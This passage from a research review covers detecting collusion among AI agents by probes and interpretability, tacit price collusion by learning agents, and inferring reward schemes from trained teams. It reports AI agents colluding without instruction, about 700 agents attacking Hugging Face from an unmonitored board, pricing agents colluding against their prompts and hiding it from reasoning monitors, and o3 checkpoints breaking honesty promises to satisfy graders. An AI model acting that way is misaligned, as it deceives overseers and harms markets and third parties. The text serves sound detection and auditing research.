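### Collusion that nobody instructed

Real colluders may have no such instruction. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an isolated evaluation found an unmonitored message board. Around 700 of them joined an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

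Rose and colleagues tested their detectors on uninstructed collusion in an environment that Shi, Zhang and Yang designed. Two agents accept or reject each other's work over ten rounds, but a software bug prevents them from sending enough information to check it properly. Some agents still accept it. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent colluded in this sense. Detectors trained on the instructed committees transferred poorly to this environment.

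| Rule | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.73 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.64 |
| Deception Split | 0.51 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.50 |
| Peak Suspicion | 0.49 |

The three rules that performed at chance use only the scores along the committee direction. The other two also use the full pattern of activity, so they may detect something other than what the committee colluders had in common. Rose and colleagues also simulated part of the Hugging Face incident, but only four agents in 1,152 runs posted a solution for others to exploit, which is too few to measure a detector's accuracy.

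Claude Sonnet 5 examined the agents' written justifications and reflections and found mentions of the coordination in only 2 of the 229 collusive rounds. The agents may have colluded without writing about it. There may also have been little coordination to write about, as Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may simply have judged the work badly.

A third explanation is that an agent could learn to accept everything because of the reward alone, without any agreement with its partner. *PROVE* (2026) analyzes an accept-or-reject game in which accepting work without evidence earns more whenever the work is right more than half the time. In its experiments, the base model succeeded at 87% of tasks, so the penalty for causing harm had to exceed about 11 on the game's reward scale before accepting work without evidence became a losing choice. The required penalty grows without limit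 as agents become more competent.

The agents' private reflections still predicted the change in behaviour. Among agents that were rejecting work, 64% accepted it next time after writing a reflection that relaxed their standards, compared with 11% after other reflections. This may help reconcile the 2 in 229 with a result from *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, in which Mohsin and Rahman analyzed episodes released by Shi and colleagues. A simple word-count classifier detected collusion with an AUROC of 0.89, while their activation probe scored 0.50. They explain that the agents discussed the collusion openly. The two studies used different runs and tested for different things. The word-count classifier could rely on words that tend to accompany collusion, without needing the explicit statement that the language model was used to find.

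### Agents who were told to collude and refused

Mohsin and Rahman's main experiment addresses the confound in NARCBench. They reused its 50 committee scenarios with groups of three to eight agents, all played by Qwen3-14B, and added several kinds of honest agent that resemble colluders. The most important are refusers, which receive the same secret instruction and private invitation as colluders, plus a sentence saying that they have decided not to go along. Other honest agents coordinate in private for honest reasons, or openly prefer the option that the colluders want.

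A probe trained by NARCBench's method could not distinguish agents that colluded from agents that refused (AUROC 0.46). Another detector, AcMAS, flags an agent whose activity differs from that of normal agents. Mohsin and Rahman's version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 19% of ordinary honest agents. Both methods evidently respond to the instruction to collude, whether or not the agent follows it.

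Mohsin and Rahman then trained a stronger probe whose honest examples included refusers and the other lookalikes. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 86% of 1,000 attempts at collusion before the vote, compared with 6% for the NARCBench method. It also separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00. But the colluders' and refusers' contexts still differed, because only the refusers had the sentence about declining, and they had also refused in the private channel. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction, the sentence and the private messages and ran the model again over the same public messages, the AUROC fell to 0.61.

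In three replications, the AUROC fell from about 1.00 to 0.75 on code review, 0.77 with a larger Qwen3 model and 0.80 with a Mistral model. The shortened contexts may explain part of each fall, since the probe was not trained on activity from them. Another comparison avoids this problem by leaving the context intact. Some colluders received the instruction but made no private deal and did not vote for the target. The probe still flagged 59% of those episodes, compared with 90% of episodes in which colluders acted and 5% of episodes with refusers.

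Measuring after the vote can also inflate results. Successful collusion by definition requires the colluders to vote for their target, so a rule that checks for such a vote has an AUROC of 0.99 once the vote is over, but there is nothing for it to check beforehand.

To find out whether the activity also contains the agent's decision, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the collusion instruction and told them the choice was theirs. By a broad definition, 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. A probe trained to separate these groups can't rely on the instruction, because every agent received it.

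| Comparison | Probe trained on instructed colluders | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice: joiners and refusers | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Instructed colluders and refusers, full context | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction and private messages removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The score of 0.73 shows that internal activity carries some information about the decision even without the instruction. This score counts agents as joining only if they both agree in private and vote for the target. It falls to 0.62 when joining is defined by votes alone. The free-choice probe also missed most attempts. The best version caught 45% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and most often raised false alarms on honest agents coordinating in private. Training on more examples did not improve it.

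Mohsin and Rahman tested whether the model uses the activity that the stronger probe detects. When they erased the probe's direction from colluders' activity while the colluders were writing, the share of collusion attempts that succeeded fell from 41% to 26%. When they erased a random direction instead, the share was 43%. Adding the probe's direction to refusers' activity did not make them collude. The direction therefore contributes to collusion but isn't enough to cause it, which fits their suggestion that it represents having a collusive goal more than deciding to act on one. Detection becomes less reliable when agents know they are being monitored and try to evade it.

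### A goal trained into the weights

If probes mostly detect an instruction, they could be useless against an agent that acquired its goal during training. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by fine-tuning adapters like those Mao and Perrault used for their Cleanup agents. One adapter learned to imitate the replies of colluders that had acted, with the instruction removed from the text. A control adapter learned to imitate honest agents that had coordinated in private. Both then worked on ten new scenarios whose prompts did not mention collusion.

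In a pilot, agents with the collusive adapter voted for the target 96% of the time, and agents with the control adapter never did. The stronger probe, trained only on instructed agents, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.995. Its AUROC was still 0.991 on public messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the target. The probe could therefore detect the collusion before it showed in the public discussion, although the agents did discuss it in the private channel.

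Mohsin and Rahman caution that the probe may have detected the style of the colluders' replies rather than a goal. Those replies could differ from honest ones in tone or phrasing, and learning to imitate them could leave a trace in the weights that the probe picks up. The control adapter rules out an effect of fine-tuning in general, but not an effect of the style of these replies. The alarm threshold also did not transfer. At the setting meant to give 1% false alarms, the probe flagged every group with collusive adapters, but also 21% of groups with control adapters and 28% of groups with no adapter.

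The adapters learned from examples of text, not from reward. An agent trained on its share of a team's profit receives no examples of collusive replies, and it might learn to collude without acquiring anything like the goal these colluders were shown. The 0.995 result is therefore only indirect evidence about agents that learn to collude from reward.

### Words that colluders have in common

Probes give a score but don't explain what an agent's activity represents. Molinari and Bettineschi used a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, to translate activity into words. In its last layer, a language model converts its activity into a score for each word it could produce. The activity in earlier layers is arranged differently, so Gurnee and colleagues, who developed the lens, estimate how a small change in an earlier layer affects the last one:

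J = average of ∂h(last layer) / ∂h(earlier layer)

The average covers many prompts and text positions. Multiplying earlier activity by J and then applying the model's usual word scores gives the words the model is disposed to produce. Each word corresponds to a direction in the activity, and the J-space contains the patterns that are weighted sums of a few of these directions.

Molinari and Bettineschi examined 100 colluders in NARCBench's committees, played by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model. Just before replying, 86% of the colluders had words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse among their top ten in at least one examined layer, compared with 33% of the same agents given honest instructions. Words of remorse, such as "apologies" and "regret", appeared for 51 colluders and only 3 of their honest counterparts. In 35 of 50 collusion runs, the two colluders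 shared one of these concepts that neither honest agent had. In 4 of 50 control runs, some pair of agents shared a concept that the others lacked.

These percentages may not hold for new runs, because Molinari and Bettineschi chose the words from those unusually common in the colluders' activity. The list also includes "wrong", "incorrect" and "bias", which could easily occur to an honest reviewer and may account for some of the 33%. And the honest counterparts had no collusion instruction, so the comparison has the same weakness that the refusers exposed. An agent that read and rejected the instruction might well represent deception and remorse too.

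The blackjack experiment provides stronger evidence because it changes the activity directly. The agent placing the bets has to decode whether the hidden count is negative, neutral or "hot". Molinari and Bettineschi exchanged the activity along the directions for "negative" and "hot" at every position except the one that produces the answer. At the stronger of two settings, the agent read 57% of negative counts as hot, compared with 2% without the exchange. Exchanging random pairs of words had no such effect. The agent therefore uses these directions to decode the signal, but the experiment doesn't explain why it colludes.

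The J-PACT detector needs no labelled examples of collusion. It identifies concepts that two agents share more strongly with each other than with the rest of the group. If zᵢ is the share of agent i's J-space activity that belongs to a concept, the overlap between agents i and j on that concept is √(zᵢzⱼ). J-PACT subtracts the average overlap across all pairs that join i or j to a third agent, and sets negative results to zero.

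Suppose the concept "secret" has a share of 0.09 in agent A, 0.04 in B and 0.01 in each of C and D. A and B have √(0.09 × 0.04) = 0.06 in common. The four pairs that match A or B with C or D average 0.025, so the contrast for A and B is 0.035. C and D have 0.01 in common, which is below that average, so their contrast is zero. J-PACT averages such contrasts over concepts, layers and rounds, and the highest-scoring pair determines the group's score.

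Averaged over four models, J-PACT had an AUROC of 0.92 on the committees, compared with 0.99 for NARCBench's probes, and both reached about 0.99 or higher in blackjack. On the six other kinds of task, J-PACT was near chance (0.52), while the probes reached 0.73. Agents have different roles in those tasks, so two honest agents can share concepts because their jobs are similar. J-PACT also had only one observation of each agent there, and it improves with more rounds.

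J-PACT, like Berg and colleagues' method for finding coalitions, detects agents whose activity is related. Shared input can produce that relation, and colluders have read the same secret instruction and the same private conversation. Honest agents with a private channel would be a good test of whether J-PACT detects collusion or only shared input, and Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark already includes such agents.

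### Where reward enters

In all of these experiments, the colluders' aim comes from a prompt or from imitation. Rose and colleagues even remove rewards from their formal definition of the game, because they consider it unclear whether language models have coherent preferences. The benchmarks therefore show that a collusive goal can be detected, but they don't show that a reward scheme can be. Linking the two would require an experiment showing that a reward scheme produces a collusive goal, and that this goal has the same internal signs when nobody has described it to the agent.

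Pricing agents are a natural place to look for collusion because the reward itself can produce it. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price. If both choose the high price, each earns 10, and if both choose the low price, each earns 6. If only one chooses the low price, it earns 14 and its rival earns 2. The table shows one seller's reward when each keeps its own profit and when both receive the average of the two profits.

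| Reward scheme and own price | Rival's price is high | Rival's price is low |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reward, high price | 10 | 2 |
| Individual reward, low price | 14 | 6 |
| Shared reward, high price | 10 | 8 |
| Shared reward, low price | 8 | 6 |

Whatever the rival does, a seller earns more from the low price under individual reward and from the high price under shared reward. Sellers with a shared reward therefore reach high prices by maximizing it, whereas individually rewarded sellers need some other reason to keep prices high, such as the prospect that a rival will retaliate against a price cut.

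Studies of pricing agents usually pay each one its own profit. They measure the outcome with the collusion index, which *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) defines as

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is the average profit per firm, π_N the profit at competitive prices and π_M the profit at monopoly prices. In the example, an average profit of 8 gives an index of 0.5.

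In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) trained actor-critic agents that observed only market prices and their own profits. The agents could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. In 36% of simulations, they had learned to punish price cuts severely enough to make a one-period cut unprofitable. Where punishment did not support the high prices, the gain from cutting them was typically on the order of hundredths of a percent.

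Other agents reach high prices without being deterred by the threat of punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) tested 2,048 trained agents against an opponent that starts with a cooperative price but punishes any undercutting forever. Within four periods, 77% undercut it, and they never returned to cooperation. The agents used Q-learning with a table that stores an estimate of future reward for every action in every situation. With 15 possible prices per firm and a memory of one period, there are only 225 situations, so researchers can trace an agent's complete strategy, although they cannot probe hidden layers because a table has none.

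### What pricing agents carry inside

*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) comes closest to testing internals. Each agent combined a table of values with a small language model. Some agents always traded against the same rival, and others met a new one after each episode. Keeping the same rival raised the collusion index by 0.27 on average over training (95% interval 0.20 to 0.35), with an increase in all 20 paired runs.

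In half of the conditions, agents couldn't see their rival's prices, so the part of the agent that set the price could not respond to a cut. Keeping the same rival raised resting prices in these conditions by about as much as it did overall. Arslan and colleagues suggest that two agents that keep meeting learn from the same run of prices, so their value estimates can rise together without either reacting to the other. About half of the predictions they derived from this explanation had the right direction.

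They also tested which part of the agent was responsible. Silencing the language model's contribution to prices left the effect unchanged in the one condition they tested, which suggests that the table of values produces it. This is limited evidence in the main design, because the table's preferred price had a lead that the language model could not overturn. In other versions, the language model overrode the table in 49% or 79% of settled cases, and the effect persisted, though prices were lower. These results identify the component that produces the effect, but not what that component represents about the rival.

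Every agent in that experiment earned individual reward, yet the amount of collusion depended on how often the same agents met. So an observer who found internal signs of high pricing couldn't conclude that the agents had been jointly rewarded.

Pricing agents built from language models are a further complication because they can collude without any training on the task. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 agents tended to collude even when their prompts told them not to. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), by contrast, telling agents not to collude pushed prices below the competitive level, almost to cost. The effect of a prompt evidently varies with the wording, the model or the market.

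Changing the payoffs may be more dependable. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found that a warning in the prompt reduced high prices without eliminating them, while having a regulator change the agents' payoffs to reflect expected damages brought prices close to the competitive level. This intervention changes how profitable collusion is, not which agent receives the money, and the results concern prices and profits.

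Written reasoning is an unreliable guide to collusion in these agents. The DeepSeek-R1 study steered agents toward strongly collusive or strongly competitive behaviour in ways that another language model could not detect from their reasoning. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) argues that monitoring cannot detect collusion from such reasoning even when the reasoning is faithful. This unreliability strengthens the case for examining agents' internal activity, but four searches of arXiv found no study that both probes it and compares individually rewarded pricing agents with jointly rewarded ones.

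The timing of measurement would matter in such a comparison. When both sellers in the example above charge the high price, each earns 10 under either scheme, so their critics should predict the same reward while prices stay there. If one seller cuts its price, its own profit rises to 14 but the average falls to 8. An experimenter could therefore select pairs from both schemes that had settled on the same high price, show them all the same sequence of prices, including a sudden cut, and compare their activity before and after the cut. Pairs trained with high prices imposed on them, and with no reward for coordinating, would help separate the effect of the reward from the effect of seeing those prices throughout training.

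## Inferring the reward scheme from a trained system

An auditor may receive a trained team with no record of how its developers divided the reward. The experiments described so far started from a known reward scheme and looked for its effects, whereas the auditor has to work backwards from the effects to the scheme. This is possible only if the team shows traces that are more likely under one scheme than under another. Bayes' rule gives their weight as evidence:

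odds after = odds before × P(traces | individual reward) / P(traces | shared reward)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds of individual reward by ten, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The traces can be anything the auditor can measure, such as action diversity or the accuracy of a probe.

### How much one measurement is worth

The StarCraft teams of Pais and Higgins provide figures for a worked example. When units could see their own type, D_act was 1.23 ± 0.06 under individual reward and 1.07 ± 0.20 under shared reward. Suppose D_act follows a normal distribution with these averages and standard deviations, and an auditor measures 1.15 in a new team, halfway between the averages. The likelihood of a reading x is

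f(x) = exp( −(x − μ)² / 2σ² ) / ( σ√(2π) )

where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation. This gives 2.73 for individual reward and 1.84 for shared reward, so the reading favours individual reward by only about 1.5 to 1. An auditor who began with even odds would now put the probability of individual reward at 60%. One who began by thinking shared reward four times as likely, because it is the default in cooperative work, would put it at 27%.

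No other reading would be much stronger evidence for individual reward. The ratio peaks at 4.7 to 1, for a reading of about 1.25. Individual reward has the higher average, but readings above 1.36 are evidence for shared reward, because shared-reward teams vary more and so produce more extreme values.

Watching the same team for longer would measure its D_act more precisely, but it wouldn't help much either, because the overlap comes from differences between training runs. If the auditor had six independently trained teams from the same developer and measured a D_act of 1.15 for each, the ratio would reach about 11 to 1.

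The calculation also assumes that the new team had the same observations as the reference teams. Pais and Higgins trained other teams with unit types masked, which lowered D_act under both schemes.

| Unit type | Reward scheme | D_act | Win rate | Likelihood of a reading of 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Individual | 1.23 ± 0.06 | 48% | 2.7 |
| Visible | Shared | 1.07 ± 0.20 | 39% | 1.8 |
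| Masked | Individual | 1.13 ± 0.08 | 39% | 4.8 |
| Masked | Shared | 0.98 ± 0.18 | 24% | 1.4 |

Individually rewarded teams with masked types have an average D_act of 1.13. If the auditor compares that value with reference teams whose types were visible, it slightly favours shared reward, so the auditor could mistake a change in observation for a change in reward. When the reference teams also have masked types, a value of 1.15 favours individual reward by 3.4 to 1. The role probe could help the auditor choose the right reference teams, because its accuracy depends heavily on whether types were visible and hardly at all on the reward scheme.

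Across the four conditions, average D_act also rises with average win rate, so a shared-reward team that trained unusually well might look individually rewarded.

All these ratios were calculated as if the averages and spreads were known exactly, but each average and spread comes from only three training runs. A 95% interval for the true spread under individual reward with visible types runs from 0.03 to 0.38. If the true spread were 0.035, a reading of 1.15 would favour shared reward by 2.2 to 1. The reference values also don't carry over to other tasks. In Tribal Village, D_act was 3.83 under individual reward and 4.11 under shared reward. That comparison used one trained team per scheme, so the reversed order may be due to chance, but both values are far above any in the StarCraft experiment.

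### Schemes that behaviour cannot separate

If two reward schemes produce the same policies equally often, the likelihood ratio between them is 1 for any behaviour. Behaviour therefore can't identify which scheme was used, no matter how much of it is collected.

The example of two agents and one fire shows which schemes an auditor could distinguish. Suppose an agent now receives a penalty of 0.2 for spraying. The table shows how much an agent gains by spraying instead of staying idle.

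| Reward scheme | Gain if teammate sprays | Gain if teammate is idle | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward, difference reward or COMA | −0.2 | 0.8 | Spray only if the teammate is idle |
| Effort split or Shapley value | 0.3 | 0.8 | Always spray |
| Mutual reward | 0.8 | −0.2 | Spray only if the teammate sprays |

An auditor who saw a well-trained agent in both situations could identify the row but not the scheme within it. In a task where work is never redundant, even individual and shared reward can favour the same policy, as in the sum game.

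Schemes in the same row may still differ in how reliably they train. Shared reward adds noise from teammates, so it may produce more failed runs than the difference reward. The failure rate would be useful evidence for someone with dozens of teams from one developer, but it is hard to estimate from a single team.

The auditor could also use the environment to check which schemes would leave the policy unchanged. Suppose both agents always spray. Under the effort split, each would lose 0.3 by stopping, so more training should change little. Under shared reward, each would gain 0.2 by stopping while the other continued, so more training should stop them from always spraying. Comparing these gains and losses is safer than comparing the sizes of the updates, because a very confident policy barely changes in a few updates under any scheme.

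A weakness of staged situations is that an agent may react to an unfamiliar one in a way its reward never encouraged. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied over 100 training sequences and tested the resulting agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They note that researchers still lack a principled account of how training history determines behaviour in such environments. The auditor should therefore prefer situations the team probably met in training.

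If the developers kept the critic, it offers a more direct test. When one agent reliably sprays and its teammate stays idle, an accurate critic for the idle agent predicts 1 under shared reward and 0 under the difference reward, although both schemes favour the same behaviour. An auditor could check across many situations whether a critic's predictions follow the agent's own earnings or the whole team's. But developers often deploy only the actor, and methods such as GRPO don't train a critic.

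### Exploration leaves traces too

Many training choices besides the reward scheme affect a network's activity. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, varied how much agents explored while they learned. They placed 900 agents on a grid, where each repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators earned 1 each and two defectors earned 0. A defector facing a cooperator earned 1 + D, and the cooperator earned −D. Every agent received the average payoff from its four games, so the reward was always individual.

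All the agents shared one network, which estimated a value Q for cooperating and another for defecting. They chose between the two actions with probabilities

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a)/τ ) / Σ exp( Q(s, a′)/τ )

The temperature τ controls exploration. If one action's value is higher by 0.1, an agent picks it 73% of the time when τ is 0.1 but only 52% of the time when τ is 1. Weng and Lee lowered τ gradually during training, starting from different levels. They then stopped all learning and tested every network at a temperature of 0.1, with 30 seeds per setting.

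Agents that had explored more during training cooperated less in the test. With D at 0.25, the gap between the values of cooperating and defecting also shrank toward zero as exploration increased. Weng and Lee divided the hidden-layer activity into two clusters and calculated a silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other. The score rose with moderate exploration and fell with strong exploration.

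Weng and Lee attribute the higher score to a population that mostly defected, with a network that represented most situations similarly. An auditor might instead take the score as a sign that the network had separated two roles more clearly. Two such teams could differ greatly in both values and geometry even under the same rule for assigning reward.

Some of the difference in geometry may come from the networks' inputs rather than the networks themselves. An agent observes only its own last action and those of its neighbours, so there are 32 possible observations. Where most agents defect, most observations consist largely of defections, so identical networks would produce different clusters there than in a more cooperative population. Weng and Lee seem to have used the observations that each population encountered. Passing all 32 observations through every network would show how much the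 networks themselves had changed.

The agents' inputs and contacts mattered as well. When Weng and Lee added both the exploration level and the stage of training to each agent's input, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased. When they connected the agents in a small-world network, which includes some long-range links, cooperation stayed low at every level of exploration. An auditor who doesn't know these settings has to average over the plausible ones:

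P(traces | scheme) = Σ P(settings) · P(traces | scheme, settings)

If visible and masked types are equally likely, the ratio for the StarCraft reading of 1.15 is 2.3 to 1. If exploration, network sharing and training length are also unknown, the auditor would need reference teams for many more combinations.

### Reading the history of a single model

Researchers have had more success in recovering the training history of single language models, provided that the training was narrow. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning. They gave both versions 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activity at each of the first five positions:

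δ = average of ( h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning )

Here h is the activity in a middle layer. They used one tool to translate δ into words, and also added a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activity as it wrote. For example, one model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When they added δ, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by writing about cats.

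Minder and colleagues gave these clues to another language model acting as an investigator. With five queries to the models, it identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An investigator with 50 queries but no clues did so for 39%. For specific details, the success rates were 30% with the clues and 1% without them.

Minder and colleagues measured clear limits to their method. They attribute the trace to overfitting, because training on examples that all share a theme pushes the model to represent that theme all the time. Broad training of the kind used to produce chat assistants left little or no trace. Mixing in one part unrelated text for every ten parts fine-tuning text weakened the trace considerably, and when the two were mixed equally, the investigators generally failed. In some cases the mixing also made the model learn less of the intended fine-tuning,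 which may partly explain the weaker trace.

Even a clear trait can come from a model the system imitated rather than from its own reward. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examined traits that a version of Google's Gemini had acquired by imitating a teacher model's answers, including confusion about dates and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test. Removing some small sets of prompts from training didn't remove these traits, but having a different teacher answer those prompts did. A team of language models could likewise inherit competitive habits from a teacher trained on individual reward, even if the team had only received shared reward.

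### Testing what a model is trying to satisfy

Minder and colleagues looked for the subject of a model's training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem closer to the auditor's. A language model may learn to do what its users or developers want, or whatever it believes the grader, the program that scores its work, will reward. The two kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what those people want.

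To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which stated that graders preferred one style of code and users preferred another. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies used a style f:

gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(users prefer f, grader prefers the alternative)

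A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader. The main analysis uses log-odds instead of plain rates so that changes still show up in styles that were already very common or very rare.

The method needs the two authorities' preferences to conflict. In early tests, the documents described only one authority, and models tended to follow it regardless of whom they had learned to please. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. When the preferences conflicted, the method identified the right authority for all three test models whose targets were known, using a set of short Python tasks.

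Højmark and colleagues then applied it to checkpoints, saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one test, the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that graders rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that they rewarded honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

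This growth may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tested the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after a similar kind of reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it means an auditor can't use the size of the gap to estimate how much reinforcement learning a model has had.

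Evidence also comes from a model's internal representations. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents training environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit, and that this distinction grew during training. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. These traces are more relevant to a reward scheme than a liking for cats is, because they concern how the model earned reward and not merely the subject of its training.

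### Predicting which traits will spread

Another approach is to calculate which habits a given reward should make more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* uses the Price equation, from evolutionary biology, for this purpose. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / E(w)

where z is the trait and w is reproductive success, which reward replaces in this simple version. In one experiment, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gave a trait no direct reward but correlated it with a quality that did earn reward. The trait spread anyway, and the equation tracked its frequency closely. A habit in a trained model is therefore weak evidence that anyone rewarded that habit.

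The same reasoning can give different predictions for different reward schemes. Suppose an agent writes long messages in half of its attempts. Its own part of the work succeeds half the time either way, but its teammate succeeds 60% of the time after a long message and 40% after a short one. If the agent receives a reward of 1 only when its own part succeeds, the covariance between long messages and reward is zero, and the habit shouldn't spread. If both agents receive 1 when the teammate succeeds, the covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5. The share of long messages should then rise by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%, in one round of selection.

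In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce a broader framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it across several reinforcement-learning pipelines. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, so an auditor would also have to match the range of tasks.

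These calculations predict the results of known training. To infer an unknown reward scheme, an auditor could compute the change expected under each candidate scheme and compare it with the actual change between two checkpoints. This would require a record of the team's attempts, or a way to recreate them.

### From one model to a team

Højmark and colleagues' use of opposing preferences should transfer well to teams of language models, with one change to the documents. One copy of an agent could be given documents stating that one way of working raises its own measured contribution and another raises the team's result, and a second copy could be given documents with the two reversed. Documents about how graders assign credit would be a poor choice, because a reward-seeking agent might follow the new rule regardless of its earlier training. An agent trained on individual reward should favor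 whichever way of working its documents say raises its own contribution. The auditor would first have to confirm this on teams trained under known schemes, as Højmark and colleagues did with their three test models.

An experimenter can test small agents such as the StarCraft units, which can't read documents, by changing the situation they face. For example, a unit could have to choose between finishing off a weak enemy for a large share of the damage and protecting a teammate whose survival matters more to the battle. The same choice should also appear with the payoffs reversed, so that a general preference for attacking isn't mistaken for an effect of individual reward.

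The activity differences of Minder and colleagues are less likely to transfer. Two teams that learn the same task under different schemes have the same subject matter, so the trace that identified topics like cats or baking would be the same in both. The collusive goal that Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned into a model's weights was also easier to detect because every training example came from a colluder, which gave the data a common theme. A reward scheme has no such theme, and although it might still shift activity consistently, the single-model results don't show that it would.

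Subtracting one network's activity from another's is meaningful only if their units play similar roles. This is plausible for language-model agents, which often start from the same pretrained model. Small agents usually start from different random weights, so the same information may be in different units, and comparing them would require measures that don't depend on matching units.

Finally, each agent's training data depends on its teammates. Whereas an auditor of a single model can change one belief and watch one policy respond, changing one agent in a team also alters what the others observe, and their reactions can hide or exaggerate the effect. Holding the teammates' actions fixed for one step would isolate the changed agent's response, and a second test that lets the teammates react would show the effect on the team.

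### What an auditor needs

The most important requirement is matched reference teams, trained under each candidate scheme with the same task, architecture, observations and exploration. The number of runs matters because the likelihood ratio depends on the spread of results across runs. With three runs per scheme, the typical error in the estimated spread is about 50%, and with 20 it is about 16%. Differences between seeds can be very large. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained one small language model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, and every run ended somewhat differently. The model chose its own reward in that informal project, which may have amplified small random differences.

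The reference teams should also include some that give no cause for suspicion. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained language models to find hidden behaviours planted in other models, and had to include targets with nothing planted to keep false alarms rare. For reward schemes, useful equivalents would be teams with an ordinary reward but unusual exploration or observations. The auditor should also be free to conclude that the evidence is insufficient.

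The auditor also needs to control the inputs, both to compare networks on the same observations and to intervene, for example by masking a unit's type or setting up a situation where individual and team success conflict.

Checkpoints can show how quickly and steadily a team learned, which may not be recoverable from the finished team. The auditor could also resume training from a checkpoint under each candidate scheme and see which one best reproduces the next checkpoint. The checkpoint should include the critic and the optimizer state, since the actor alone doesn't determine how training continues.

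Where training records exist, they are better evidence than any of these reconstructions. In September 2026, Ai2, the research institute that develops Olmo, described how the interpretability company Goodfire had investigated the model's greater tendency to answer harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of this tendency to training examples that marked a compliant answer as the better one. Its researchers used the training data, intermediate checkpoints, recipes and evaluations, as well as the finished model.

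In a task where agents' contributions differ, a log showing identical rewards for every agent at every step is strong evidence of shared reward. But a COMA team's log would look the same, because COMA divides the credit only in the update. To tell the two apart, the auditor would need the training code or a log of the advantages.
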